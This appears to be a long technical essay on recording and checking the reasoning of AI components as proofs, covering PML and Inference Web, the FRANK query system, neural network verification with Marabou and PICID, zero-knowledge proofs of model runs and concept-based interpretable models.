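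The third premise holds surprisingly well for text because analysts can read the text themselves. An analyst who reads English and follows the aircraft back to the sentence will see at once that the author meant the airport, and she would see it just as well if the record didn't name the rule. The recorded step helps her find the right sentence and see which question to ask about it. This helps considerably when there are 75 megabytes of text, but only if she can answer the question herself. A model might instead use two hundred columns of account data to predict whether a borrower will default. A step with the columns as its premises and "will default" as its conclusion would have the same form, but a bank clerk who looked at the columns would usually have no opinion about whether the conclusion was right.

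She would then have to rely on the model's record of past errors, and in information extraction that record was discouraging. Weischedel and Boschee, in *What Can Be Accomplished with the State of the Art*, acknowledged that F1 scores were still low after more than 25 years of research. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of extracted facts that are correct, and recall, the share of the correct facts that the program finds, so a program has to do well on both to score highly.) They still thought the field had useful applications, and described three. Language models have since changed the field greatly, but a reader still needs to know how often the particular program she is using is wrong. Ferrucci and colleagues list an engine's authors, their contact details and a description of its capabilities as things a user might want from the repository, but they don't mention its error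 rate.

Some of the judging can be automatic. IBM's mapping software included a module that compared the extracted statements with the ontology and excluded those that violated its constraints. If the ontology states that aircraft cannot be inside people, the module will find a contradiction in the Reagan case, and it can withdraw the statement that Reagan is a person, the statement that the aircraft is inside him, or both. Only the first is the right correction. The module used simple heuristics to choose the order in which it considered statements, so which ones it kept depended partly on that order. Ferrucci and colleagues report that the module made the results substantially more precise. This is probably their paper's best argument for putting extraction and logic into one framework, since the prover's knowledge could expose mistakes that the text programs could not detect. But the module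 only catches errors that contradict the ontology. If the annotator had confused Fred Center with his brother, the mistake would not have violated any constraint in an ordinary ontology.

Mislabeling a name can also cause a system to miss a fact. *A Method of Recognizing Entity and Relation* gives the example of a program that mislabels "Boston" as a person. A second program that looks for people's birthplaces considers only places, so it will never find that Poe was born in Boston. An analyst who asks where Poe was born then gets no answer and no proof to examine.

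The same paper points out that relations can also help identify entities. If a program has established that X was born in China, then X is a person, even if the entity annotator labelled the name differently. Later systems therefore often worked out entities and relations jointly, looking for the combination of labels with the fewest inconsistencies. This is awkward for Ferrucci's scheme because a proof cannot be circular, and in a joint system "Boston is a place" partly supports "Poe was born in Boston" and vice versa. The natural solution is to record the joint program as a single step that concludes all the labels at once, but then the reader can no longer inspect the entities separately.

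### What happens to a confidence score

Many learned components return a score with each label, such as 0.9 for Person. The score is useful both to readers and to systems that chain several components together, but PML makes it harder to show or use because none of the seven fields in an inference step is meant for a score.

An engine could include the score in its conclusion, so that the node set contains "'Fred Center' names a person, with score 0.9". This preserves the score, but it turns the conclusion back into a claim about the model, and a theorem prover that needs the premise "Fred Center is a person" cannot use it without a rule for removing the score. The developers could instead store the score with PML's trust ratings. The prover can then use the premise as usual, but it will reach its conclusion in the same way whether the rating is 0.9 or 0.4.

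Even with every score on record, somebody has to decide how to combine them. Suppose the entity annotator has a score of 0.9, the relation annotator 0.8 and the coreference resolver 0.9. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the steps before it were correct, the probability that all three are correct is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648.

But developers often measure each program separately, in which case the scores are overall success rates. The chance that at least one of the three is wrong is then at most 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4, if their mistakes never coincide, and at least 0.2, if the other two fail only when the relation annotator does. So the scores only narrow the probability that all three are correct to between 0.6 and 0.8. A program needs information about what the scores mean to choose the right calculation. Both calculations also assume that the scores are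 calibrated, so that labels with a score of 0.9 are correct nine times out of ten.

### Several learners at once

GILA, the Generalized Integrated Learning Architecture, combined several learning programs to solve problems such as airspace conflicts. Michaelis, Ding and McGuinness (2009) built an explainer for it in *Towards the Explanation of Workflows*. They identified the provenance information in GILA's execution logs and translated it into PML 2. They then added more details from the logs to form what they called a RITE network, which stores relationships, identifiers, types and explanations for the states of a workflow. They also displayed the provenance as a graph.

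This is Ferrucci's method on a larger scale. The explainer shows which components produced which results from which inputs, without having to show how the learners work internally. Michaelis and colleagues argue that putting a log into a formal language does not by itself make it understandable, so they added explanations for individual states and links.

Unlike a statement extracted from text, such as "'Fred Center' names a person", a proposal to delay one flight so that another can use the same airspace is neither true nor false, though it may be safe or unsafe, cheap or expensive. A record can justify the statement that a learner proposed the delay, which is a claim about the model, or the statement that the delay removes the conflict, which is a claim about the world. Someone with a map and a timetable can check the second claim without knowing anything about the learner. When a component's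 proposals are this easy to check, a reader can judge them even if the component is opaque.

### Regression inside an inference graph

*Explainable Inference in the FRANK Query Answering System* (Nuamah and Bundy, 2020) describes how FRANK, the Functional Reasoner for Acquiring New Knowledge at the University of Edinburgh, answers questions. FRANK goes further than the IBM system by passing uncertainty from step to step and allowing the proof to include the data it learns from. It uses its own format rather than PML, but its records have a similar structure.

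One example question is what the population of France will be in 2026. No source that FRANK searches contains the answer, so it breaks the question into smaller ones about France's population in other years, between 2010 and 2018. It retrieves these figures from the World Bank and Wikidata and fits a regression function to them, which for a simple regression means finding the line that passes closest to the points. It then extends the function to 2026. The answer is 69,247,799, which FRANK displays as 69,250,000.

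FRANK stores this as an inference graph with two kinds of node. A *z*-node is a question, and an *h*-node is an operation that might answer it, such as regression. The operations below a question are alternatives, but each operation needs answers to all the smaller questions below it. Nuamah and Bundy define a proof as a part of the graph in which every question has exactly one operation below it, except for questions FRANK can look up. This is much like choosing one inference step for each node set in PML.

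FRANK then passes values up the proof. If the operation *h* has *m* children with the values *v*₁, …, *v*ₘ, the question above it gets the value *h*(*v*₁, …, *v*ₘ). For France, *h* fits a function to the populations and reads off the value for 2026. FRANK passes uncertainty estimates up in a similar way. It shows the uncertainty of a numerical answer as an error bar, because a probability would not be meaningful for a single number like 69,247,799. The operations include the rules for combining uncertainties, so a reader doesn't have to guess how to combine a column of separate scores.

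The bigger difference from the IBM system is that FRANK learns while answering the question. It fits its function to France's population data at that point, so the training data are the premises of the step. The IBM system's text annotators were already trained, and their training examples did not appear in the proof. With FRANK, a user can see the years, the populations, their sources and a graph showing how well the line fits. For a linear regression, FRANK also returns the coefficients, so anyone can repeat the calculation with a pocket calculator. A user can also dispute a specific choice, such as starting the data as early as 2010.

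Repeating the calculation confirms only what the fitted function predicts. France's population will match the prediction only if the trend continues, and no population figure from before 2019 can establish that it will. Nuamah and Bundy discuss a similar case, in which a user who expects Brexit to cause many EU citizens to leave the UK might distrust a forecast for 2025 based on earlier censuses. They planned to let such a user insert her own estimate for 2021 and rerun the inference. An inference graph suits this well because it shows where the new figure goes.

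FRANK's explanations in English are less informative than the graph. FRANK produces them by filling in templates, and the template for regression contains only the statement that FRANK generated a regression function from times between two dates. Nuamah and Bundy mention that the method may also be a neural network, and refer to a question comparing the future populations of Ghana and Belgium. The explanation for that question uses the same template, so a reader of the text alone could not tell whether FRANK had fitted a straight line or trained a network.

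That question also shows that a regression step can give varying results. The prediction for Belgium in 2030 is 12,224,774 in the shorter of two published explanations and 12,214,670 in the longer one. Nuamah and Bundy note that their answers depended on live data at the time of each query, which may account for the difference. A neural network can also give slightly different results each time it is trained. The difference doesn't change the answer to the question, since the prediction for Ghana in 2022 is nearly 32 million. But reproducing such a step requires a record of the data FRANK retrieved, as well as the name of the source.

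Another example asks for the population in 2025 of the European country that had the highest GDP in 2010. The explanation correctly identifies Germany and gives a predicted population of 85,632,039, but the answer printed next to it is 8,176,000. That answer may be a misprint or a figure from another run. Nuamah and Bundy's evaluation would not have caught the discrepancy, because they only ran six questions and showed that larger settings produced more detailed explanations. They left users' preferences for a later study.

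## Writing a model's arithmetic as a deduction

FRANK's proof about France's population contains one step for the whole regression, and IBM's records contained one step for each run of an annotator. A developer who wants more detail can record the arithmetic inside such a step. This is always possible for a model with fixed parameters, because running it on one input is a finite sequence of operations, each of which computes a new value from values the program already has. The record can list the inputs and parameters as premises and treat each operation as a rule. It repeats the steps of a loop each time the program runs them, and it lists any random number the program draws as another premise.

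### A path through a decision tree

The easiest model to write out is a decision tree, which consists of if-then statements to begin with. Suppose a clinic uses this invented tree to decide whether a nurse should refer a patient to a doctor:

- Does the patient have a fever? If not, don't refer. If so, go to the question about coughing.
- Does the patient have a cough? If so, refer. If not, go to the question about vaccination.
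- Has the patient had a recent vaccination? If so, don't refer. If not, refer.

For a patient with a fever and a cough, the derivation is:

1. The patient has a fever.
2. If the patient has a fever, the tree goes to the question about coughing.
3. Therefore, the tree goes to the question about coughing.
4. The patient has a cough.
5. If the tree goes to the question about coughing and the patient has a cough, the output is "refer".
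6. Therefore, the output is "refer".

Line 3 follows by modus ponens, and so does line 6 once we join lines 3 and 4 with "and". Each question on the path adds one more step of this kind, so the length of the proof depends on the number of questions on a patient's path, not on the size of the tree. A balanced tree with 1,024 possible endings needs only ten questions per patient. Even if a training algorithm chose lines 2 and 5, a doctor can dispute them just as a specialist could dispute one of MYCIN's rules.

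### A small neural network in six steps

A neural network has no if-then statements to copy, so the record has to consist of arithmetic. Here is an invented network for the same clinic. Its inputs are 0 for no and 1 for yes: *x*₁ is fever, *x*₂ is cough and *x*₃ is recent vaccination. It computes

*h*₁ = max(0, 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₃ − *x*₂)

*s* = 2*h*₁ − *h*₂ − 1

and its output is "refer" if *s* is above 0. Each *h* is a neuron, which here means a weighted sum followed by an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The usual name for that operation is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. A neuron is active when its sum is positive and inactive when ReLU has set it to zero.

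For a patient with a fever, a cough and no recent vaccination, the input is (1, 1, 0). The table is a made-up example of how the calculation could be recorded in PML's terms.

| Node set | Conclusion | Rule | Antecedents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1 = 2 | Weighted sum | *x*₁ = 1; *x*₂ = 1; weights for *h*₁ |
| B | *x*₃ − *x*₂ = −1 | Weighted sum | *x*₂ = 1; *x*₃ = 0; weights for *h*₂ |
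| C | *h*₁ = 2 | Maximum with zero | A |
| D | *h*₂ = 0 | Maximum with zero | B |
| E | *s* = 3 | Weighted sum | C; D; weights for *s* |
| F | The output is "refer" | Threshold | E |

The record also needs six leaves, all direct assertions, which brings the total to twelve node sets. The three inputs come from the nurse's form, and the three sets of weights come from the file that stores the model. A and B both use *x*₂ = 1, but it needs only one node set because both steps can cite the same address.

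A version of A with a missing premise would violate PML's conditions for a well-formed step, but one with an arithmetic mistake would not. The conclusion pattern for a weighted sum is an equation with a number on the right, so 5 fits it as well as the correct value, 2. That the number must be correct is a side condition, and Pinheiro da Silva and colleagues treat checking side conditions as further verification, separate from well-formedness. A program can easily do this check by adding 2, 1 and −1.

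Repeating the calculation for all eight inputs gives:

| Fever | Cough | Vaccination | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *s* | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Don't refer |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 | Don't refer |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Don't refer |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Don't refer |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Refer |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Don't refer |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | Refer |
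| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | Refer |

The output is "refer" exactly when "*x*₁ and (*x*₂ or not *x*₃)" is true, so the network refers patients who have a fever, unless they have had a recent vaccination and have no cough. The decision tree gives the same eight answers, but it never checks vaccination for patients with a cough, whereas the network uses *x*₃ for every patient. The tree's derivation would therefore be an unfaithful account of the network.

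### What the six steps establish

The trace is a sound proof that the network outputs "refer" for (1, 1, 0). This claim is only about the model, so it would still be true if the nurse had ticked the wrong box or the patient only needed to rest. Whether the proof describes the network the clinic ran depends on its leaves. If the clinic had updated the network but the record cited the old file, every step would be correct arithmetic, but the proof would describe the old network.

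The trace does not contain the formula "*x*₁ and (*x*₂ or not *x*₃)". Proving that the network always agrees with the formula requires all eight traces (48 steps) and a final step that combines the cases. Each further yes-or-no input doubles the number of cases, so 30 inputs give more than a billion. If an input can take any value in a range, as body temperature can, no list of traces can cover every case.

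### Length and rounding

Even for one input, the length of the proof depends on what counts as a step. The fever network takes six steps if a weighted sum is one step, and ten if each multiplication, addition, subtraction, maximum and comparison is separate. The choice matters more for larger networks. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) uses ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with six hidden layers of 50 neurons. With one step per sum and one per maximum, the hidden layers take 600 steps. With one step per multiplication, the connections between those layers alone take 5 × 50 × 50 = 12,500. A language model with seven billion parameters performs roughly one multiplication per parameter for each word or part of a word, so reading the steps for a single word at one per second, without stopping, would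 take more than 200 years.

The rules also have to allow for rounding, because computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits. Suppose the developers of the fever network divide all the weights in the score by 3. With exact arithmetic this changes no output, since *s* becomes a third as large and keeps its sign. But suppose the computer keeps only two decimal places. It then stores 2/3 as 0.67 and 1/3 as 0.33. For a patient with a fever, a recent vaccination and no cough, the score should be exactly 0, but the computer gets

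0.67 − 0.33 − 0.33 = 0.01

and the output changes to "refer". The other seven outputs stay the same, so the network now refers everyone with a fever. Real computers keep many more digits, but a score that should be exactly zero can still end up on the wrong side.

There are two ways to handle rounding in a trace. One is to use the rules of exact arithmetic, but the proof then describes an ideal network, and its conclusion may differ from the program's actual output. The other is to build the rounding into the rule, so that "rounded sum" takes two numbers and gives the number nearest their sum that the computer can store. This rule is sound for the program, but rounded sums don't obey ordinary algebra. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding 0.4 again still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total is then 101. The trace therefore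 has to specify the order of the additions. PML is well suited to this because it keeps the antecedents of a step in order, though Pinheiro da Silva and colleagues intended it for logical rules, some of which match their premises by position.

### Proofs that cover every input in a range

A trace covers only one input, but an engineer checking safety needs to know whether any input in some range leads to a dangerous output. Programs called verifiers try to answer this. If a dangerous input exists, the verifier can return it, and anyone can check it by running the network. If the verifier reports that none exists, the user has to trust a large and complicated program. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) made a verifier called Marabou produce a proof in that case. They believed no other verifier for neural networks did so at the time.

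Their worked example is a network that computes

*b*₁ = *x*₁ − *x*₂, *f*₁ = max(0, *b*₁), *b*₂ = −2*f*₁, *f*₂ = max(0, *b*₂), *y* = *f*₂.

The query is whether *y* can be between 0.25 and 0.5 when *x*₁ is between 2 and 3 and *x*₂ is between −1 and 1. ReLU is what makes this hard, since everything else in the network is linear. The verifier therefore splits the problem according to whether each neuron is active or inactive, and looks for a contradiction in each case:

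- If the first neuron is inactive, *b*₁ is at most 0. But *x*₁ is at least 2 and *x*₂ is at most 1, so *b*₁ is at least 1.
- If the first is active and the second is inactive, *y* is 0, which is outside the range.
- If both are active, *b*₂ is at least 0. But *b*₂ then equals −2(*x*₁ − *x*₂), which is at most −2.

No other case is possible, so the answer is no. The proof is a tree with a branch for each split and a contradiction at each leaf.

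Finding a contradiction among thousands of equations can take a long search, but checking one is easy because of a result called Farkas' lemma. In the version that Isac and colleagues use, if a set of linear equations has no solution within given bounds, there is a list of multipliers that proves it. Multiply each equation by its number and add the results. The left side of the total ought to equal zero, but even its largest possible value within the bounds is negative. When both neurons are active in the example, there are five equations and the multipliers are (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0). The total is

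−2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ − *b*₂ = 0,

and the left side is at most −4 + 2 − 0 = −2. The checker doesn't have to know how the verifier found the multipliers. It only has to multiply, add and compare, and to confirm that the branches cover every case.

Isac and colleagues tried this on 45 ACAS Xu networks with four properties each, and Marabou reported "no violation" for 113 of the 180 queries. The checker rejected 77 of the proofs' more than 1.46 million leaves, probably because of rounding, and accepted every leaf for 97 of the 113 queries. cvc5, a solver with more reliable arithmetic, confirmed within 20 seconds per leaf that the contradictions at the 77 rejected leaves were real, so Marabou's answers were right even though some of its proofs contained errors. Producing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, with some of Marabou's usual shortcuts turned off because Isac and colleagues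 had not yet adapted them.

Such a proof covers infinitely many inputs, but its conclusion is still a claim about the model. If the engineers chose the wrong property, the network can satisfy it and still steer an aircraft badly. The proofs are also unlikely to stay short in general, because the number of cases can double with each neuron. A method that always gave proofs of manageable length would settle whether NP equals coNP, an open problem in complexity theory.

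### Checking the checkers

Verifying the verifier would make these proofs unnecessary, but *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes that as close to infeasible because mature verifiers are so complex. A checker can be much smaller, but it can have the same weakness as the verifier. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes, for example, that Marabou's own checker used rounded arithmetic.

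Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, therefore wrote a new checker in Imandra, a programming language with exact arithmetic and its own theorem prover. They used the prover to show that the checker's core is correct, meaning that if it accepts a list of multipliers, the equations have no solution within the bounds. They proved only part of what is needed to certify the rest of the program, such as the code that handles case splits. They also found that the greater reliability made it harder to check large proofs.

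Another way to avoid rounding is to write the multipliers as exact fractions. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes this so that users need not trust the solver that found the multipliers. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), the time to check the multipliers for one contradiction grows only in proportion to the number of nonzero entries in the equations and the length of the fractions. However, a proof may contain hundreds of thousands of contradictions.

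Many of those are unnecessary. While Marabou searches, it derives tighter bounds on the neurons and stores a proof of each one in case it needs the bound later. In *Proof Minimization*, Isac and colleagues start from each contradiction, trace which bounds it used, and delete the rest. They then look for used bounds that can be removed without losing the contradiction. In their example, the left side of a total is at most −2, and one derived bound accounts for −1 of that. Without that bound the maximum is −1, which is still negative, so the bound is unnecessary. The table gives averages over the queries that every version of the program solved. Size is the number of lists of multipliers in a proof.

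| Test set | Size before | Size after | Checking time before | Checking time after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66.4 s | 7.8 s |
| Cersyve (control systems) | 163,592 | 51,284 | 13.8 s | 2.6 s |
| Cora (images) | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 s | 266 s |
| MaxLeaky (simple queries) | 55,343 | 34,853 | 2.7 s | 1.9 s |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,017 | 0.32 s | 0.11 s |
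| SafeNLP (language) | 55,067 | 10,119 | 5.9 s | 1.0 s |

Deleting unused bounds also lets the program prove more properties, which the averages don't show. On ACAS Xu, the original program ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 queries and proved 82 properties. When it deleted unused bounds as it ran, it never ran out of memory and proved 107 properties, though 29 queries then exceeded the five-hour limit. Even the shorter proofs are far too long to read. The average ACAS Xu proof still has more than 50,000 lists of multipliers for a network of 300 neurons.

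### A standard format for the proofs

Marabou's proofs had their own format, so only checkers written for Marabou could read them. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier that writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for solvers of this kind. An Alethe proof is a list of assumptions and steps. Each step gives its conclusion, rule and premises, much like a PML inference step without the provenance. Alethe also has a rule called "hole" for steps that the program leaves unproven, which is a counterpart to PML's unregistered rule.

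One of their examples is a network with two hidden neurons whose output is *f*₂ − *f*₁. They want to show that the output never falls to −2 when the inputs are between 0 and 1. A person might reason that *f*₂ is never negative and *f*₁ is at most 1, so the output is at least −1. The Alethe proof takes 18 assumptions and 17 steps, three of which derive a bound that the rest of the proof doesn't use. (PICID would normally remove these.)

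In a version revised in 2026, Isac and colleagues tested PICID on four sets of queries. An independent checker with exact arithmetic accepted more than 99% of the proofs (500 of 504 when PICID ran on a single processor core). Of the other four, two were invalid and two had holes. One of the proofs with holes was for a query that PICID answered wrongly, and the hole gave the user a warning by marking the part of the search where the error could have occurred. PICID reported "no violation" 558 times, but 54 of those answers had no proof because PICID settled the query while simplifying the problem beforehand, a stage the proofs do not yet cover. About 90% of the "no violation" answers therefore had a complete, checked proof.

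Checking was also slow. The ACAS Xu proofs took an average of 503 seconds each to check, not much less than the 631 seconds PICID needed to find them. NeuralSAT, a faster verifier, established 135 ACAS Xu properties to PICID's 95, but its checker confirmed only 58 of its proofs, compared with 94 for PICID. Isac and colleagues had technical trouble generating NeuralSAT's proofs, so this may understate what it can do. NeuralSAT is faster partly because it uses approximations that are harder to justify step by step. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* observes that verifiers that give probabilistic guarantees still lack certificates, and that writing them would require formal libraries for probability theory.

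### Cryptographic proofs that a model ran

"Proof" has a different meaning in cryptography. Suppose a company sells the fever network as a service and keeps the weights secret. A clinic may want to check that each answer came from the network it is paying for and not a cheaper one. The company can publish a commitment, a digital fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer it sends a proof, which is a short string that lets the clinic verify, with a negligible chance of error, that the committed weights produce this output from this input.

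To make the string, the company writes the calculation as a set of equations much like the six steps of the trace. The clinic learns that some values satisfy all the equations, but not what those values are. If the proof is zero-knowledge, meaning that it reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim, the clinic never sees that *h*₁ was 2 or that a fever has a weight of 2. A PML trace has the opposite purpose, which is to let people look at the steps.

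The same technique can apply to verification. Isac and colleagues mention zero-knowledge proofs that convince others that a verifier's result is correct without disclosing the network's weights. An airline could then learn that a supplier's network satisfies a safety property without seeing its design.

### Models whose steps already have meanings

Some researchers have instead changed the model so that a record of its steps contains statements people can understand. In *Logical Explanations for Deep Relational Machines Using Relevance Information*, Srinivasan, Vig and Bain (2019) use a deep relational machine, a neural network whose inputs are true-or-false features defined in logic, such as "the molecule contains a seven-membered ring connected to a lactone ring". A proof of the network's output could therefore start from facts a chemist can understand and verify.

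A deduction that wrote out the network's arithmetic would soon become unreadable, because only the inputs have logical definitions and the hidden layers are like those of any other network. To explain a prediction, Srinivasan and colleagues fit a separate logical model that approximates the network's predictions for cases near the one being explained. The explanation is post hoc, even though it uses the same vocabulary as the network.

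The features can lose information too. In a classic puzzle, the task is to distinguish eastbound trains from westbound ones. One rule is that a train is eastbound if it has a car that is both short and closed. Srinivasan and colleagues split this into two features, "has a short car" and "has a closed car", and rewrite the rule using them. A train with a short open car and a long closed car has both features but doesn't satisfy the original rule. The developers would have to add "has a short closed car" as a separate feature. There are often too many possible features to list, so Srinivasan and colleagues choose them partly at random.

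They report that their networks predict about as well as the best published results in inductive logic programming, the branch of machine learning that learns logical rules. Logical inputs therefore don't seem to make the networks much less accurate than other logical methods, but the comparison doesn't show how an unrestricted network would do on the same data. The more obvious drawback is the work required of experts, who have to define the rings and other structures and judge which of them matter for the preferred explanations.

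Barbiero, Marra and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Interpretable Reasoning*, put the readable part at the end of the model. They count a system as interpretable to a user if the user can interact with it and accurately predict its outputs. Testing this completely is impractical, as was the table of the fever network, because *n* yes-or-no variables have 2ⁿ combinations. Their solution is to have a neural network generate a set of concepts that people understand and the weights of a simple model that uses those concepts. The program then runs the simple model to get the output.

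One example is a self-driving car deciding whether to brake at a junction. The network estimates how true it is that there is an ambulance and that the light is green, and it gives the ambulance a weight of 2. If the estimates are 0.9 and 0.8 and the green light has a weight of −1, the score is 2 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.8 = 1, and the car brakes. A passenger can follow this calculation and could predict that, with the same weights, the car would not brake if there were no ambulance.

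The passenger doesn't have to understand the camera image to check that last step. Barbiero and colleagues call this a Markovian property, meaning that a step can be understood from its immediate inputs, without the steps before it. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) makes the similar point that if two photographs lead to the same concepts, one test of the final step covers both, even if the photographs differ in every pixel. The fever network has this structure too, since anyone who knows *h*₁ and *h*₂ can compute *s* without asking about the patient.

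But the step that produces the concepts is as opaque as IBM's entity annotators. If the network mistakes a white van for an ambulance, the final calculation will still be correct, but the car will brake for no reason. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that the concepts need separate verification. Developers usually teach models of this type their concepts from labelled examples, which can be expensive. Labelling 10,000 photographs for 20 concepts requires 200,000 labels.

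Barbiero and colleagues argue that their design keeps the full power of a neural network, because the weights can change with every input. They present no experiments, so the effect on accuracy is unknown. Changing the weights with every input makes the final step less informative. The design allows the network to base a braking decision on information that its concepts don't capture, and then give whatever concept is present a weight large enough to produce that result. The passenger would see a correct calculation in which a cloudy sky had a weight of 10. Using the same weights for every photograph would prevent this, but then the final step would be an ordinary linear model, which may be too simple to drive a car.

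## How Inference Web shortens a proof for a reader

A proof can consist of steps that anyone could follow and still be too long to read. Pinheiro da Silva and colleagues note that proofs in Inference Web can easily have hundreds or thousands of node sets, and that users often need only a few key ones. The project therefore needed ways to abstract a justification, which means replacing it with a shorter one that has the same conclusion and hides or merges steps. Its tools can do four things:

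- show only the part of the proof near one conclusion
- list the statements that the proof starts from, with their sources
- hide the small steps that a particular engine happens to use
- merge a pattern of steps into one step with its own name

### The lens and the list of sources

Inference Web's browser displays proofs through a "proof lens". The user chooses a conclusion as the focus and sets a magnitude, the maximum number of inference steps the browser follows along any path. In McGuinness and Pinheiro da Silva's example, the magnitude is two. The Wine Agent has concluded that a course needs a white drink because it is a seafood course, and the browser displays the step behind this conclusion and the steps behind its premises. Clicking a premise makes it the new focus. The browser loads a node set only when the lens reaches it, so a user can open a large proof without downloading all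 of it.

The prototype could display up to five levels below the conclusion. If every step has two premises, five levels can contain up to 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 lines. Distance from the conclusion is also a poor guide to importance. The proof may rely on a doubtful newspaper report six steps away, which a five-level display would omit, while every step it shows is modus ponens.

A later browser, Probe-It!, can show the whole proof as a graph or a single step on its own. *User Interfaces for Portable Proofs*, by Pinheiro da Silva and colleagues, gives an example from the puzzle about Aunt Agatha, in which one intermediate conclusion is that the butler hates himself. The single-step view shows this conclusion with its antecedents, and the rule and prover used to derive it. It also shows the final conclusion and the question the prover was answering, which helps users who have lost track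 of why the step is there.

The list of sources does the opposite of the lens. It keeps the leaves of the proof and omits everything between them and the final conclusion. These leaves are the ground assertions, which are conclusions that an engine took directly from a source. The list works well when the reasoning is routine and the reader's doubts are about the sources. But on two research programmes for intelligence analysis, the lists could still be long.

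### Derived rules and tactics

Unlike the lens and the list, the other two operations change the steps of the proof. Pinheiro da Silva and colleagues observed that many users don't want to see modus ponens over and over. The developers of the prover JTP chose such small rules to make it efficient, not to suit human readers.

A rule that an engine implements directly is a primitive rule of that engine. Modus ponens is primitive for some engines, but others can derive it from another rule, resolution. Which steps are primitive therefore depends on the engine, so a tool that hides them has to take into account which engine produced the proof.

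Inference Web replaces the modus ponens steps with a derived rule, because deleting them would leave nothing to connect the premises to the conclusion in the browser. The registry stores the smaller steps behind that rule as a pattern, which is a proof with variables instead of particular names. Each node set in the pattern must have exactly one inference step, so the pattern describes a single proof rather than a graph of alternatives.

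Combining logical steps is often not enough to make a proof understandable, because the result may still be logic that no one would use in conversation. McGuinness and Pinheiro da Silva therefore use tactics, which are rules tied to axioms of the language in which the knowledge is written. For OWL or its predecessor, these axioms state what terms such as "subclass" mean.

### Shortening the TonysSpecialty proof

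Pinheiro da Silva and colleagues don't print a shortened version of their proof that TonysSpecialty is seafood, but it is easy to see how one would work. With the likely steps filled in, the full proof is:

1. TonysSpecialty is of type crab. (Direct assertion)
2. If a thing is of type *C*, then, if *C* is a subclass of *D*, the thing is of type *D*. (Language axiom)
3. If crab is a subclass of *D*, then TonysSpecialty is of type *D*. (Modus ponens, from 1 and 2)
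4. Crab is a subclass of seafood. (Direct assertion)
5. TonysSpecialty is of type seafood. (Modus ponens, from 3 and 4)

The natural tactic here is class inheritance, which derives "*a* is of type *D*" from "*a* is of type *C*" and "*C* is a subclass of *D*". Its stored pattern is the five lines above, with *a* replacing TonysSpecialty, *C* replacing crab and *D* replacing seafood.

Furtado, Pinheiro and colleagues (2007), in *Abstracting Web Agent Proofs into Human-Level Justifications*, describe the program that applies such patterns, the Inference Web Abstractor. It matches the patterns in a repository against the original proof, replaces machine-level rules and axioms with more meaningful rules, and may drop intermediate results. For TonysSpecialty, this would involve three operations:

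1. *Match.* The abstractor compares the pattern's last line with line 5, which sets *a* to TonysSpecialty and *D* to seafood. It then works back through the antecedents. Line 4 sets *C* to crab, and line 1 agrees.
2. *Replace.* It creates a step whose rule is class inheritance, whose antecedents are lines 1 and 4, and whose conclusion is line 5. Lines 2 and 3 drop out of the explanation.
3. *Keep the original.* The full proof stays available, so a user who asks why class inheritance holds can get lines 2 and 3 back.

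The reader now sees three lines: TonysSpecialty is crab, crab is a kind of seafood, and so TonysSpecialty is seafood.

The short version keeps the conclusion and both premises that a diner might dispute. But it omits the reason the merged step holds, so the reader has to know it already or ask. It can also omit alternative proofs. Suppose the menu lists TonysSpecialty under "Seafood", which gives line 5 a second justification. The pattern matches only the proof from crab, so a diner who doubts that the dish is crab wouldn't learn that the menu independently supports the same conclusion.

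### When the hidden line is the doubtful one

Hiding line 2 does no harm, because it is part of what "subclass" means. But a pattern can hide a factual claim in exactly the same way. When the coreference resolver confused the CEO Fred Center with a convicted fraudster, the full record contained the line "Fred Center and F. W. Center are the same man". A large collection would contain a great many such lines, most of them dull, so someone might reasonably write a pattern to hide them:

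- *X* is the CEO of company *C*.
- *Y* has a conviction for fraud.
- (Hidden) *X* and *Y* are the same person.
- Therefore, the CEO of *C* has a conviction for fraud.

The list of sources wouldn't help an analyst who saw only the other three lines, because the hidden line is not a ground assertion. The resolver derived it from the two documents, so the list would contain only those documents. She could still expand the step and find the mistake, but she would first need a reason to suspect it.

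This pattern differs from class inheritance in where the hidden line came from, which PML records. A program could therefore hide a line only if it is a language axiom or follows by sound rules from such axioms and the lines still shown. Anyone who accepted the visible premises and the meanings of the words would then have to accept the conclusion. Tactics come close to meeting this condition because they are tied to language axioms. The explanations would be longer. An answer that links ten mentions of Fred Center, for example, could need nine lines to identify them with one another, but an analyst may need to check those lines.

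### A step with nothing inside it

A user can expand class inheritance into an axiom and two uses of modus ponens, but can't expand the step that labels "Fred Center" a person, because entity recognition is a primitive rule of the annotator. The abstractor can merge this step with its neighbours but can't divide it.

A developer could make "run the network" a derived rule that expands into the annotator's arithmetic, but for a network of realistic size, expanding it would replace one step that is too large with thousands that are too small. The TonysSpecialty proof has a useful level in between because people had already defined the idea of a subclass. Most groups of neurons don't match any such idea, so the developer has nothing to name an intermediate step after.

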